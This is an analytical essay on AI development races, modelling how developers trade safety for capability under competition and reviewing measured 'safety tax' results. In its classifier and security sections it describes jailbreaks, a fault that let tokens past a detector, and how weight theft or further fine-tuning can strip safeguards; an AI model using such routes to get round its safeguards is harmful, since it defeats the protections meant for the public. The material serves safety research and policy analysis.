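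Races with two actions are better suited to studying how players react to one another, and whether a group's behaviour shifts gradually or abruptly as the risk changes. Testing the shape of the tradeoff would require an experiment in which players choose among several levels of safety in each round. One group would lose the same number of steps for each increase in safety, while another would lose few steps for the first increases and many for the last. The prize, the setback rule and the total number of steps lost at full safety would be the same for both groups.

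## How suddenly safety falls when competition tightens

In the example race, a small rise in m can take safety from full to none on the linear frontier (k = 1 in the family s^k + p^k = 1) while barely lowering it on the quarter circle (k = 2). As k increases from 1 to 2, the sudden drop in safety turns into a gradual decline.

On any of these frontiers, a unit of safety reduces performance by (s/p)^(k−1). It therefore costs the developer mV × (s/p)^(k−1) in the race and saves it L in disaster losses. Setting the two equal gives

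s/p = (L/(mV))^(1/(k−1))

The exponent, 1/(k−1), determines how strongly developers respond to competition, and it grows without limit as k approaches 1. A 1% rise in m lowers the ratio of safety to performance by about 1% when k is 2, by nearly 10% when k is 1.1, and by 63% when k is 1.01.

| Safety at | m = 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 2 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
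| k = 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| k = 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the linear frontier produces a true jump in safety. At k = 1.01, developers keep at least a little safety and a little performance at every m, but in practice the drop is almost as sudden, with safety falling from 0.9 to 0.1 as m rises from 0.245 to 0.256. At k = 1.1, m has to rise from 0.21 to 0.31 for safety to fall by the same amount.

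Yet a frontier with k = 1.1 is hard to tell from a straight line. Where safety and performance are equal, both are 0.53 instead of 0.5. So evidence that a real frontier is concave would not be very reassuring, because it would rule out a drop in safety at a single value of m, but not a collapse over a range of m too narrow for anyone to react to.

### Races with several equilibria

If developers' choices depend on each other, which they don't in the example race, the same race can have several equilibria. Developers can then move from a careful equilibrium to a reckless one even if the safety–capability tradeoff stays the same.

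This can happen in Polborn's model, where the developer that gives its AI the most freedom determines the risk for everybody. A catastrophe reduces each developer's payoff by 1, winning is worth π and losing is worth nothing. If x_i is the freedom developer i allows its AI, its odds against rival j are (x_i/x_j)^m. (Polborn uses another letter, and this m is on a different scale from the one in the example race.) It is always an equilibrium for every developer to drop all its restrictions, because if the others have done so, a developer that keeps its own is more likely to lose and makes nobody safer.

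More careful equilibria may exist too. With N developers, a shared level of restraint can last only if

m × π(N − 1)/(N² + Nπ) ≤ survival elasticity

The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when the loosest developer loosens its restrictions by 1%. In Polborn's illustration, a 1% loosening lowers that chance by 2%, from 60% to 58.8%, so the elasticity is 2. The left side of the condition is what a developer gains by loosening.

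Suppose the prize is only 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. The left side is then m/42 for two developers and m/46.5 for three. Two developers are therefore harder to restrain. To turn this into probabilities, Polborn assumes that the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to x, which makes the elasticity equal to the risk divided by the chance of survival. These are the lowest risks that developers can sustain:

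| Decisiveness | Two developers | Three developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m = 3 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| m = 30 | 41.7% | 40.5% |

The condition above ensures only that no developer gains by loosening its restrictions slightly. For three developers at m = 30, a risk of 39.2% would meet it, but each developer would then gain by loosening its restrictions by another 2%. The 40.5% in the table comes from Polborn's full condition, which also ensures that no developer gains by loosening them further.

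When the prize is large, adding developers can make them harder to restrain. With a prize of 10, the left side is 0.42m for two developers and 0.54m for four. The developer that values winning most determines the lowest sustainable risk for everyone. If one of two developers has a prize of 1 instead of 0.1, that risk rises from 6.7% to 33% at m = 3, even though the other developer's preferences haven't changed.

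Suppose that an AI without restrictions carries a 50% risk. At m = 3, two developers with a prize of 0.1 could settle in an equilibrium with a risk of 6.7%, 50%, or anything in between. The risk in the safest equilibrium rises smoothly with m and reaches 50% at m = 42. But the developers could jump to 50% long before that if each expected the other to do so. Polborn gives some reason to doubt that they would, since the safest equilibrium is a natural one to coordinate on and would be the only equilibrium if the developers moved one after another instead of simultaneously.

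How easily a group tips also depends on how many members are already careful. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, if players can't switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, an unstable mixture separates the all-Safe and all-Unsafe equilibria. The payoffs imply that if players copy whoever earns more, Safe play spreads at a maximum risk of 60% only when more than 68% of players are already Safe, while at a maximum risk of 90%, 3% is enough.

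Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find an overlap in the timing of releases like the one Fudenberg and Koh find for pacing and racing. In their model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. In the simplest version, testing reveals for certain whether the product is safe. If only one firm releases early and both products turn out to be safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market.

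Suppose that each of two firms' products has a 55% chance of being unsafe, that an unsafe product loses as much as a safe one earns, and that the correlation between the two products' safety is 0.5. If the whole market is worth 1 in each of two equally important periods, a firm that releases early and alone expects to lose 0.1 in the first period. If both firms release early, they split the market and its losses, so each expects to lose 0.05.

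| Share the first mover keeps | Equilibria |
| --- | --- |
| Below 65% | Both wait |
| 65% to 81% | Both wait, or both rush |
| Above 81% | Both rush |

In the middle range, each firm expects 0.29 if both wait and 0.24 if both rush, but neither wants to wait if the other rushes. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the first mover's advantage grows slowly, firms that trust each other could keep waiting until the first mover's share reached 81%, and then both would rush. Lowering the share to 80% might not get them to wait again, because rushing remains an equilibrium down to 65%.

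Similar products make this worse. If the two products are always either both safe or both unsafe, the limits fall to 61% and 72%. A firm with a safe product is then sure to face a rival that also has one, so a head start is worth more.

### When safer technology makes a race riskier

Developers can also respond abruptly to the danger of the technology itself. In a preliminary 2022 draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states race to deploy a new technology, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. The leader can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In the low-enmity example (e = 0.3), the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The draft varies the risk of the most powerful version and tracks the least dangerous equilibrium.

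The states' behaviour changes when that risk passes about 17%, and again at about 20%. The last column follows from the draft's parameters.

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Risk over the whole race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just below 17% | Both deploy it | 18% |
| 17% to 20% | The laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version | 9% to 10% |
| Above 20% | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |

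A safety improvement can backfire, as reading the table upwards shows. If researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 15%, the states stop holding back, and the risk over the whole race rises from 4% to 16%. Even cutting it to 5%, the lowest value in the example, would leave the risk over the whole race at 5%, above the original 4%. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because of a seatbelt.

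The states' expectations magnify the change. The leader stops deploying the weaker version at about 20%, although that version is no more dangerous than before. It can wait because a tie would now be less dangerous. When enmity is 0.6, the risk over the whole race peaks at a higher level, and the technology has to be more dangerous before the states hold back.

Some of the abruptness comes from the set-up. A state that can only wait or deploy one of two versions has to change its behaviour in steps, so these jumps are weak evidence that states with finer choices would also change suddenly. The idea that riskier behaviour can offset safety gains depends less on the set-up. The public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that when competitors aren't deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer.

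Modeling Cooperation, which worked with one of the same researchers, thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to raise total risk in practice. In its model, that requires a particular rule for who wins and an improvement that works at every level of performance. A partial loss of the safety benefit is easier to produce. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

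### Rivals, resources and the strength of the contest

More rivals make developers less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' formula. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree, but they also find a point, which they call the critical market size, where the effect of resources reverses. Below it, achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) has a positive expected value for the firms. Above it, the risk of catastrophe makes the expected value negative, but the firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

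Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds the critical size, extra resources raise the risk. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one. This reversal need not involve a sudden fall in safety. If the effect of resources on safety changes continuously with the number of firms, it is close to zero near the critical size.

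With Gan's numbers, the takeoff period lasts 18 months if three labs race, but 69 months if they all follow a common rule designed for their joint benefit. In the table, the research share is the fraction of compute that each lab puts into making its AI more capable, and it can't exceed 95%.

| Scenario | Research share | Months | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
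| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Four labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The research share rises steeply with the number of labs, even though this model has no linear frontier. A third lab more than quadruples the share, and a fourth raises it to the ceiling. The reason is similar to the one for k close to 1. Another month of delay removes 5.0 percentage points of cumulative hazard at a research share of 11%, and 8.3 points at 50%. Because this benefit changes so little over such a wide range of shares, a modest change in the benefit labs require before accepting a delay greatly changes the share they choose.

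The probability of catastrophe changes much less than the research share. Making the contest half as decisive cuts the research share by more than four fifths but lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 49%, partly because research has diminishing returns. Whether a fall in restraint looks sudden therefore depends on which of the two you measure.

An intermediate research share is stable only if the benefit of another month of delay rises with the share at that point. In the 9-month takeoff described earlier, this condition fails at 50%. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would settle at 50%, but no strength achieves this if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. With the strength held fixed, labs choose 33% when the takeoff lasts 36 months, 37% at 24 months and 50% at 18 months, but they choose the ceiling at 12 months. They also choose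 the ceiling if safety research is a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, and the probability of catastrophe is then 89%.

Gan also asks how much of the gap between 75% and 6% comes from the contest for the prize, and how much from each lab ignoring most of the danger it creates. Without the contest, labs would use 0.33% of their compute for research and the probability would fall to 12%, closing 91% of the gap. If labs kept competing but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would use 3.1% and the probability would be 33%. Removing the contest after that would close only the remaining 39% of the gap. Neither cause alone would produce a research share near 50%. Their effects multiply because a lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed.

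The contest matters less if the technology is less dangerous to begin with. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if that is the first change made and 20% if it is the second.

### Warning signs

An observer who sees only the developers' safety levels would get much more warning of a fall on some frontiers than on others. On the quarter circle, safety falls steadily from 0.78 to 0.75 to 0.72 to 0.69, so the observer could predict the last level from the first three. At k = 1.1, the successive falls grow from 0.11 to 0.18 to 0.21, which gives some warning but less time to act. On the linear frontier, developers choose full safety right up to the threshold, so the observer gets no warning.

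On the linear frontier, the developer's incentive to stay safe shrinks before its safety does. Dropping all precautions would lower its payoff by 1 at m = 0.20, by 0.6 at m = 0.22 and by only 0.2 at m = 0.24. To anticipate a fall in safety, a regulator would have to estimate this margin rather than rely on a good safety record. It could do so, for instance, from the business a company expects to lose through delay and the damages it would pay after a disaster.

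The margin is also less informative when there are several equilibria. In the numerical case based on Choi and colleagues' model, when the first mover keeps 70% of the market, a firm that expects its rival to wait would lose 0.035 by rushing, so its restraint looks secure. But if it comes to expect that the rival will rush, it gains 0.015 by rushing as well. A believable rumour that the rival will rush could therefore end the restraint, even if the technology, the prize and the law stay the same.

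### Liability rules and minimum standards

A liability rule works by raising L, and near the linear threshold a small change in L can reverse the outcome. At m = 0.26, raising L from 5 to 5.3 takes developers from no safety to full safety. At m = 0.24, lowering L from 5 to 4.7 takes them from full safety to none. On the quarter circle, the first change raises safety from 0.69 to 0.71, and the second lowers it from 0.72 to 0.70.

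In *The Suicide Region* (2025), Tan likewise derives a critical level of private liability. With the earlier numbers for Tan's deployment race, players with an AI worth 2 would deploy it if the liability were just under 3 and hold it back if the liability were just over 3.

A minimum standard instead sets a floor on s directly, without changing L. Suppose a regulator in the example race can either raise L from 5 to 9 or require a safety level of at least 0.8.

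| Decisiveness | Linear, L = 9 | Linear, standard | Quarter circle, L = 9 | Quarter circle, standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| m = 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| m = 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

On the linear frontier, liability does as well as the standard or better until m reaches 0.45, and then it fails completely. A regulator who set L at 9, believing m was 0.4, would get full safety if m was 0.4 but none if it was 0.5. The same mistake would make no difference under the standard. On the quarter circle, the mistake lowers safety under liability only from 0.75 to 0.67, and the regulator could notice and correct it.

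The standard also has a weakness, because somebody has to measure safety. If the regulator's test overrates every system by 0.1, developers will meet the standard with a true safety level of 0.7. But the error stays at 0.1 as competition tightens. The case for a standard is therefore strongest when the frontier is close to linear and nobody knows m very well. When the frontier is clearly concave, liability has the advantage that developers keep improving safety if they can do so with less loss of capability, whereas a standard gives them no reason to exceed the required level.

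Liability can also become too large for a developer to pay, and any amount beyond that point would no longer deter it, because it would go bankrupt anyway. To get a safety level of 0.95 on the quarter circle at m = 0.5, the regulator would have to set L at about 30, which is more than the whole prize.

The developers might welcome a standard that binds them both. At m = 0.5, each expects a payoff of 9 under such a standard. Without any policy, each expects 5 on the linear frontier and 7.2 on the quarter circle. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita makes the related point in the UChicago Harris article that companies calling for regulation need not be acting out of public spirit, since common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. But if the standard bound only one developer, that developer would expect 1 and its rival 13 on the linear frontier at m = 0.5.

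When a race has several equilibria, liability may not be enough to move developers out of a bad one. In Polborn's model, with two developers and m = 3, doubling everyone's loss from a catastrophe lowers the risk in the safest equilibrium from 6.7% to 3.5%. But maximal recklessness remains an equilibrium however large the loss is, because a developer can't reduce the danger alone. Limiting how much freedom any developer may give its AI eliminates the worst equilibrium by removing the most reckless options.

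The numerical case based on Choi and colleagues' model shows a milder version of this problem. If the first mover keeps 75% of the market, firms that expect each other to wait will wait as long as an unsafe product loses at least 0.97 times what a safe one earns. To stop firms that expect each other to rush, the loss has to exceed 1.11 times those earnings. Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability so that firms' joint interests match society's, and then reducing first-mover advantages and the similarity between products. They concede that policymakers may have little influence over the last two, in which case direct regulation based on risk assessment may be warranted.

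The effect of a safety standard also depends on what it covers. Gan considers a rule that makes every lab put 25% of its compute into safety research instead of 5%. Labs respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also set their speed, the probability would fall to 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can lower the risk without slowing the race. If only one of the three labs limited its speed, cutting its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 57%.

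## What the measured costs of safety say about the shape

An experiment can reveal a frontier's shape only if it measures both safety and performance at three or more safety levels on one system, with nothing else changed. Measurements at two levels give only the average performance lost per unit of safety gained. For example, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on a reasoning model as the fall in its reasoning performance after safety training. If training lowers risk by 40 points and performance by 8, performance may have fallen by 1 point over the first 20 points of risk reduction and by 7 over the last 20, or the reverse.

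The points also have to lie on the frontier, where no available method gives more performance at the same level of safety. Suppose the best methods give a performance of 100 with no safety, 95 at half safety and 70 at full safety, which is a concave frontier. A developer that uses an inefficient method to reach half safety might get a performance of only 80, which is inside the frontier. An observer who used that result as the middle point would wrongly conclude that the frontier was convex.

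### Classifier safeguards

Anthropic protects some of its models with classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous content. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version aimed at chemical weapons. It raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. It also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, so the same hardware would produce about 19% fewer answers, and it refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. An earlier prototype refused far more ordinary traffic, but it used a different underlying model and different rules, so it does not provide a third point on the same safety–capability curve.

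*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. Testers tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| System | Classifier compute | Vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
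| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the prompt. The cascade screens all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and sends about 10% of that traffic to one that uses more. The production system screens first with a probe, a simple formula that is applied to the protected model's internal activity and needs almost no compute.

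The differences between these rows mostly come from the frontier moving. If the rows were points on one frontier, extra safety would take less compute, since the last system used the least compute and had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities. The cascade matched the exchange classifier's robustness with 5.4 times less compute. A factor of 3 came from an updated classifier and a more efficient pipeline, which moved the frontier outwards. The remaining factor of 1.8 came largely from adding a first screening stage that uses little compute. Anthropic could arguably have done that earlier, in which case the exchange classifier was inside the frontier even when it was new.

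The differences in robustness are also uncertain. Even if every attempt were independent, one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the last generation's measured rate of 0.019. The systems also protected different models, and the testers' questions and rewards changed.

Cunningham and colleagues came closer to tracing a frontier by varying only how suspicious the probe had to rate a conversation before a second classifier checked it. They used the same 7,000 or so recorded exchanges from jailbreak attempts throughout and held refusals of ordinary conversations at 0.1%. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Adding the second classifier, with just 1% of the compute needed to check everything, was enough to beat the second classifier working alone. The other 99% could therefore lower the attack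 success rate by less than 1.4 percentage points, so the compute needed to block another attack almost certainly rises over this range. This is expected when a developer checks the most suspicious conversations first.

### Reasoning accuracy after safety training

The largest losses appear in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained three such models on 1,000 safety examples from either SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning, or DirectRefusal, whose examples contain a short fixed thought and a refusal. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy, followed by the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

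| Model and test | Before | SafeChain | DirectRefusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-32B, average of three tests | 63.4%, 60.4% | 56.3%, 30.8% | 32.5%, 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B, GPQA (science questions) | 58.6%, 60.4% | 51.5%, 30.8% | 35.4%, 0.8% |
| DeepSeek32B, GPQA | 55.6%, 50.7% | 54.6%, 42.1% | 40.4%, 6.3% |
| LIMO32B, GPQA | 49.5%, 29.5% | 41.4%, 30.5% | 34.9%, 1.2% |

The first three rows look concave. In the top row, SafeChain lowers accuracy by 0.24 points for each point of harmful answers removed, and moving from SafeChain to DirectRefusal lowers it by 0.79 points for each further point removed. LIMO32B doesn't fit the pattern, because SafeChain made it less accurate and slightly more harmful, which puts that result well inside the frontier.

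Rescaling each row to run from no safety to full safety and fitting it to the family s^k + p^k = 1 gives a k of about 1.56 for the top row, 1.35 for the same model on GPQA alone, and 1.44 for DeepSeek32B. In the example race, a 1% rise in decisiveness would lower the ratio of safety to performance by about 1.8% at k = 1.56 and by nearly 3% at k = 1.35. So the choice of benchmark alone considerably changes how abruptly safety would fall.

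A deeper problem with these estimates is that the three points come from two datasets rather than from different amounts of one treatment. DirectRefusal may reduce accuracy more than is necessary to make a model safe. In the top row, the three points would lie on a straight line if a better method reached the same safety with an accuracy of 49% instead of 32.5%.

Such an improvement is plausible. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way of rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own reasoning. Training on the rewritten examples improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on DirectRefusal, while maintaining safety. Much of the original loss may therefore have come from training the model on unfamiliar text.

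### Varying the strength of one measure

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, changed only one thing. They gave a small Brazilian language model the same safety examples in six training runs, but varied the share of general-purpose examples mixed in with them. These are the results for five of the mixes:

| General examples | Harmful requests refused, of 16 | Harmless requests refused, of 34 |
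| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 10% | 16 | 11 |

Going from the 50% mix to the 40% mix, the model refuses one more harmful request and one more harmless one. Refusing the next harmful request means refusing two more harmless ones, and moving to 10% adds six more harmless refusals with no measured gain. The cost of safety rises, but the rise from one to two depends on a single question. Menezes and colleagues also trained each mix only once, and a model that already refuses all 16 harmful requests can't show further improvement. The 60% mix does worse than the 40% one, either by chance or because it lies inside the frontier.

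When tested on more questions, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, compared with roughly 1% to 3% before safety training, and its scores on Brazilian exams hardly changed. But those scores were already close to chance, so the model had little accuracy to lose.

Larger models show a similar pattern at first. *DataRx* (2026) covers three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a few safety examples from one dataset were added to their training on maths problems, attacks succeeded much less often. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. In some cases, though, adding still more safety examples made attacks succeed more often, perhaps because the model learned the particular examples too closely.

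Developers can also steer a model while it runs, by shifting its internal activity towards refusal. According to *AlphaSteer* (2025), older steering methods leave usefulness unchanged at low strengths but reduce it as they block more attacks. The loss of usefulness therefore starts near zero and grows, as on the quarter circle. *AlphaSteer*'s method largely avoids this loss by leaving the model's activity almost unchanged when a prompt is harmless. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that read images, and reports better safety with about the same usefulness. This means some of the curvature in the older results came from steering every prompt equally.

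The loss also varies between models. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), steering one 7-billion-parameter model reduced unsafe answers by about 41% and average accuracy by 1.8 points. Another model of the same size lost considerably more accuracy. These before-and-after comparisons show that models lose accuracy at different average rates as safety improves, but not whether the rate rises along the way.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) gives reason to avoid drawing smooth curves through a few points. It tested 7-billion-parameter models at many closely spaced strengths of alignment training. Capabilities changed abruptly, and those lost when the training was too strong did not recover when the strength was reduced again. If this is common, a developer can't always regain capability by weakening alignment training, and its safety–capability frontier depends partly on its earlier choices. Results also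 varied so much between runs that a single run at each setting, as in Menezes and colleagues' experiment, could be misleading.

### Averaging models

Averaging the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of two models also gives intermediate points. *SafeMERGE* (2025) combines parts of a model trained for a task with parts of a safety-trained one. The best balance between task performance and safety came from giving the safety-trained model a share of only 10% to 40%. This suggests that the first units of safety reduce capability only slightly, although which balance is best depends on how much one values each aim.

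Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged models from before and after the training that turns them into assistants. On GPQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.5% before this training and 29.1% after it. An average with 70% of the weight on the trained model scored 33.0% and was much less overconfident than the trained model. Judged by accuracy and confidence alone, the released assistant was therefore inside its frontier. But toxicity rose as they gave the original model more weight, so the assistant may still have been on the frontier between accuracy and toxicity.

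For larger models, accuracy formed a smooth concave curve when plotted against the averaging weight. The weight doesn't measure safety, so this curve is not a safety–performance frontier. Plotting accuracy against toxicity could produce a different shape.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a concave frontier from theory. Safety and capability are two directions in the space of a model's internal activity, with an angle α between them, and training can move the model by at most a distance B. For a change in capability of C, the largest possible gain in safety is

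C cos α + √(B² − C²) × sin α

When the safety and capability directions are at a right angle, the tradeoff curve is a quarter circle. The model can then make the largest possible gain in safety without losing any capability, though it forgoes a further improvement in capability. The tradeoff is a straight line only if the two directions are exactly opposite. At an angle of zero, where Young places the straight line, safety and capability rise together in the formula.

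The frontier in Young's theory is curved because the set of possible changes is a ball, so the curve is partly built into the assumptions. The theory also describes only small changes and average prompts, and Young expects safety against deliberate attackers to require giving up more capability. Under the theory, the capability of an average of two models lies on a straight line between theirs, so the average can't be more capable than both. Hu and colleagues' averaged models were more accurate than both of the models they combined, which suggests that the straight-line approximation fails for changes as large as those made by ordinary training.

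### Refusals and the probability of disaster

These experiments all measure safety by test results, usually refusals or harmful answers, whereas safety in the race models is the probability of avoiding disaster. The test results can also disagree with each other. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that models complied with harmful requests more often than they gave harmful answers, so counting only refusals would miss some safe answers. Refusal counts can also make a model look too safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that a model can refuse most requests and still be dangerous on the few it answers.

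The conversion to probabilities can reverse the shape. Suppose that an attacker makes 100 independent attempts and needs only one success.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 86% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

Cutting the success rate from 86% to 5%, roughly the change in unrefused attempts that Sharma and colleagues measured, would hardly affect this attacker. Cutting it from 5% to 0.1% would remove most of the danger. If both cuts required giving up the same amount of capability, the frontier would look concave when safety is measured by success rates, and convex over this range when it is measured by the probability of disaster. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone building a weapon needs many good answers instead of one, which is why Sharma and colleagues concentrated on jailbreaks that work across most questions.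 But persistent attackers are a reason to doubt that large early gains on a benchmark, made with little loss of capability, are equally large gains in safety.

### Free safety and biased samples

Some safety methods seem to reduce performance little or not at all. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), on building safety into a model's initial training, reports no apparent loss of helpfulness and no increase in wrongful refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) restrict safety training to changes that should leave a model's general abilities intact. According to Young, their method reduced scores by less than 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in maths and coding.

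*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) describes training only selected parts of a model, which gave better results on both safety and usefulness than safety training on the whole model. Whole-model training was therefore inside the frontier once the selective method was available. A developer that switches methods gets a one-time improvement in both, but then has to decide again how much performance to give up for more safety. The improvement from switching doesn't show how much performance the next unit of safety would sacrifice.

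Published methods are also a biased sample. Researchers have a reason to publish methods with small side effects, and developers have a reason to adopt them, so the available measurements are concentrated where adding safety reduces performance only slightly. On the quarter circle, raising safety from 0 to 0.6 lowers performance by 0.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers performance by 0.44. A researcher who sampled only the first range would measure it correctly but miss most of the performance lost at full safety. This selection makes the average loss look low and leaves almost no measurements near full safety, where the shape matters most for corner solutions.

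### Costs that come in lumps

The experiments above also leave out measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, that may have little effect until a developer completes them. Anthropic's classifiers run alongside the model, so a thief with the weights could run the model without the classifiers. The thief could also weaken the model's safety training, since *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that further training can make models more harmful. Against a capable thief, both safeguards therefore depend on security good enough to prevent the theft. But partial security may stop less capable thieves, so a developer may need to make several large investments in security, one for each class of attacker.

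Evaluations are another candidate, because a test reduces risk only if someone acts on a bad result. Suppose that a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a test which finds 80% of dangerous systems lowers performance by 2 points through delay. A developer that releases the system regardless of the result loses the 2 points without reducing risk. If the developer instead stops the release after a bad result, it loses another 30 points. Ignoring false alarms, this happens 8% of the time, so the expected loss rises by only 2.4 points, while the risk falls by 8 percentage points. All of the risk reduction comes from this second loss, which makes the frontier convex in this region.

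In a small real example from Sharma and colleagues, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had detected the attack, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) through after the warning. Detection gave incomplete protection until Anthropic also had a working way to stop the answer.

### How well the assumed returns hold up

Jensen and colleagues cite several studies of how neural networks improve with compute to support the power law in performance, but only two studies for safety. Even the performance studies mostly measure test results, which may not translate directly into a chance of winning. The square-root returns in their main illustration are assumed, like Gan's, not estimated.

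The classifier results can't be used to estimate the missing exponent, α, because the method changed at every step. In Jensen and colleagues' formula, a better method raises the productivity A, not the returns to compute, α. Treating A as constant gives values of α that make no sense. Suppose that the odds of safety are inversely proportional to the rate of vulnerabilities. The step from the last-generation system to the exchange classifier would then imply an α of about 1.8, or strongly increasing returns. The step to the cascade would imply an α of about zero, and the step to the production system would imply a negative α.

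Experiments that vary one setting are more informative, and most of them suggest that, over the middle of the range, each further gain in safety requires a larger loss of capability. They support diminishing returns as a working assumption for a single method, at least when safety is measured by a test score. They don't support the square root in particular, and they don't rule out a nearly straight frontier. To test the modellers' assumption directly, researchers would have to hold a method fixed and estimate the probability of serious harm at several budgets.

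## How AI companies adjust safety under competitive pressure

If the tradeoff between safety and performance is linear, and a disaster's only effect on a company is a separate loss, the company would take every precaution or none. Companies with a lot to lose would take every precaution until competition became tight enough, then abruptly switch to none. The rest would take none from the start. If the tradeoff is concave, most companies would take some precautions but not all. As competition increased, they would first drop the precautions that reduce performance the most for each point of risk removed.

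Companies don't publish the probability that their systems will avoid a disaster, so these predictions can only be compared with what companies visibly do.

### Testing time

A company can easily adjust how long it tests a model before release. The Financial Times (2025), in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine a new model, o3. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with more frequent model improvements, alongside slower investigations by experts.

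If the automated tests find as much in a week as people used to find in six months, the safety–capability frontier has moved outwards and safety hasn't fallen. But one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, which gives some reason to doubt that a week of automated tests finds as much. Settling the question would require knowing how many problems testers found in each week of work on both models.

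OpenAI made a large cut, from six months to a week, but kept its other safeguards. Cutting selectively fits a concave frontier better than a linear one. In the earlier example with four precautions, the delay was also the first one dropped.

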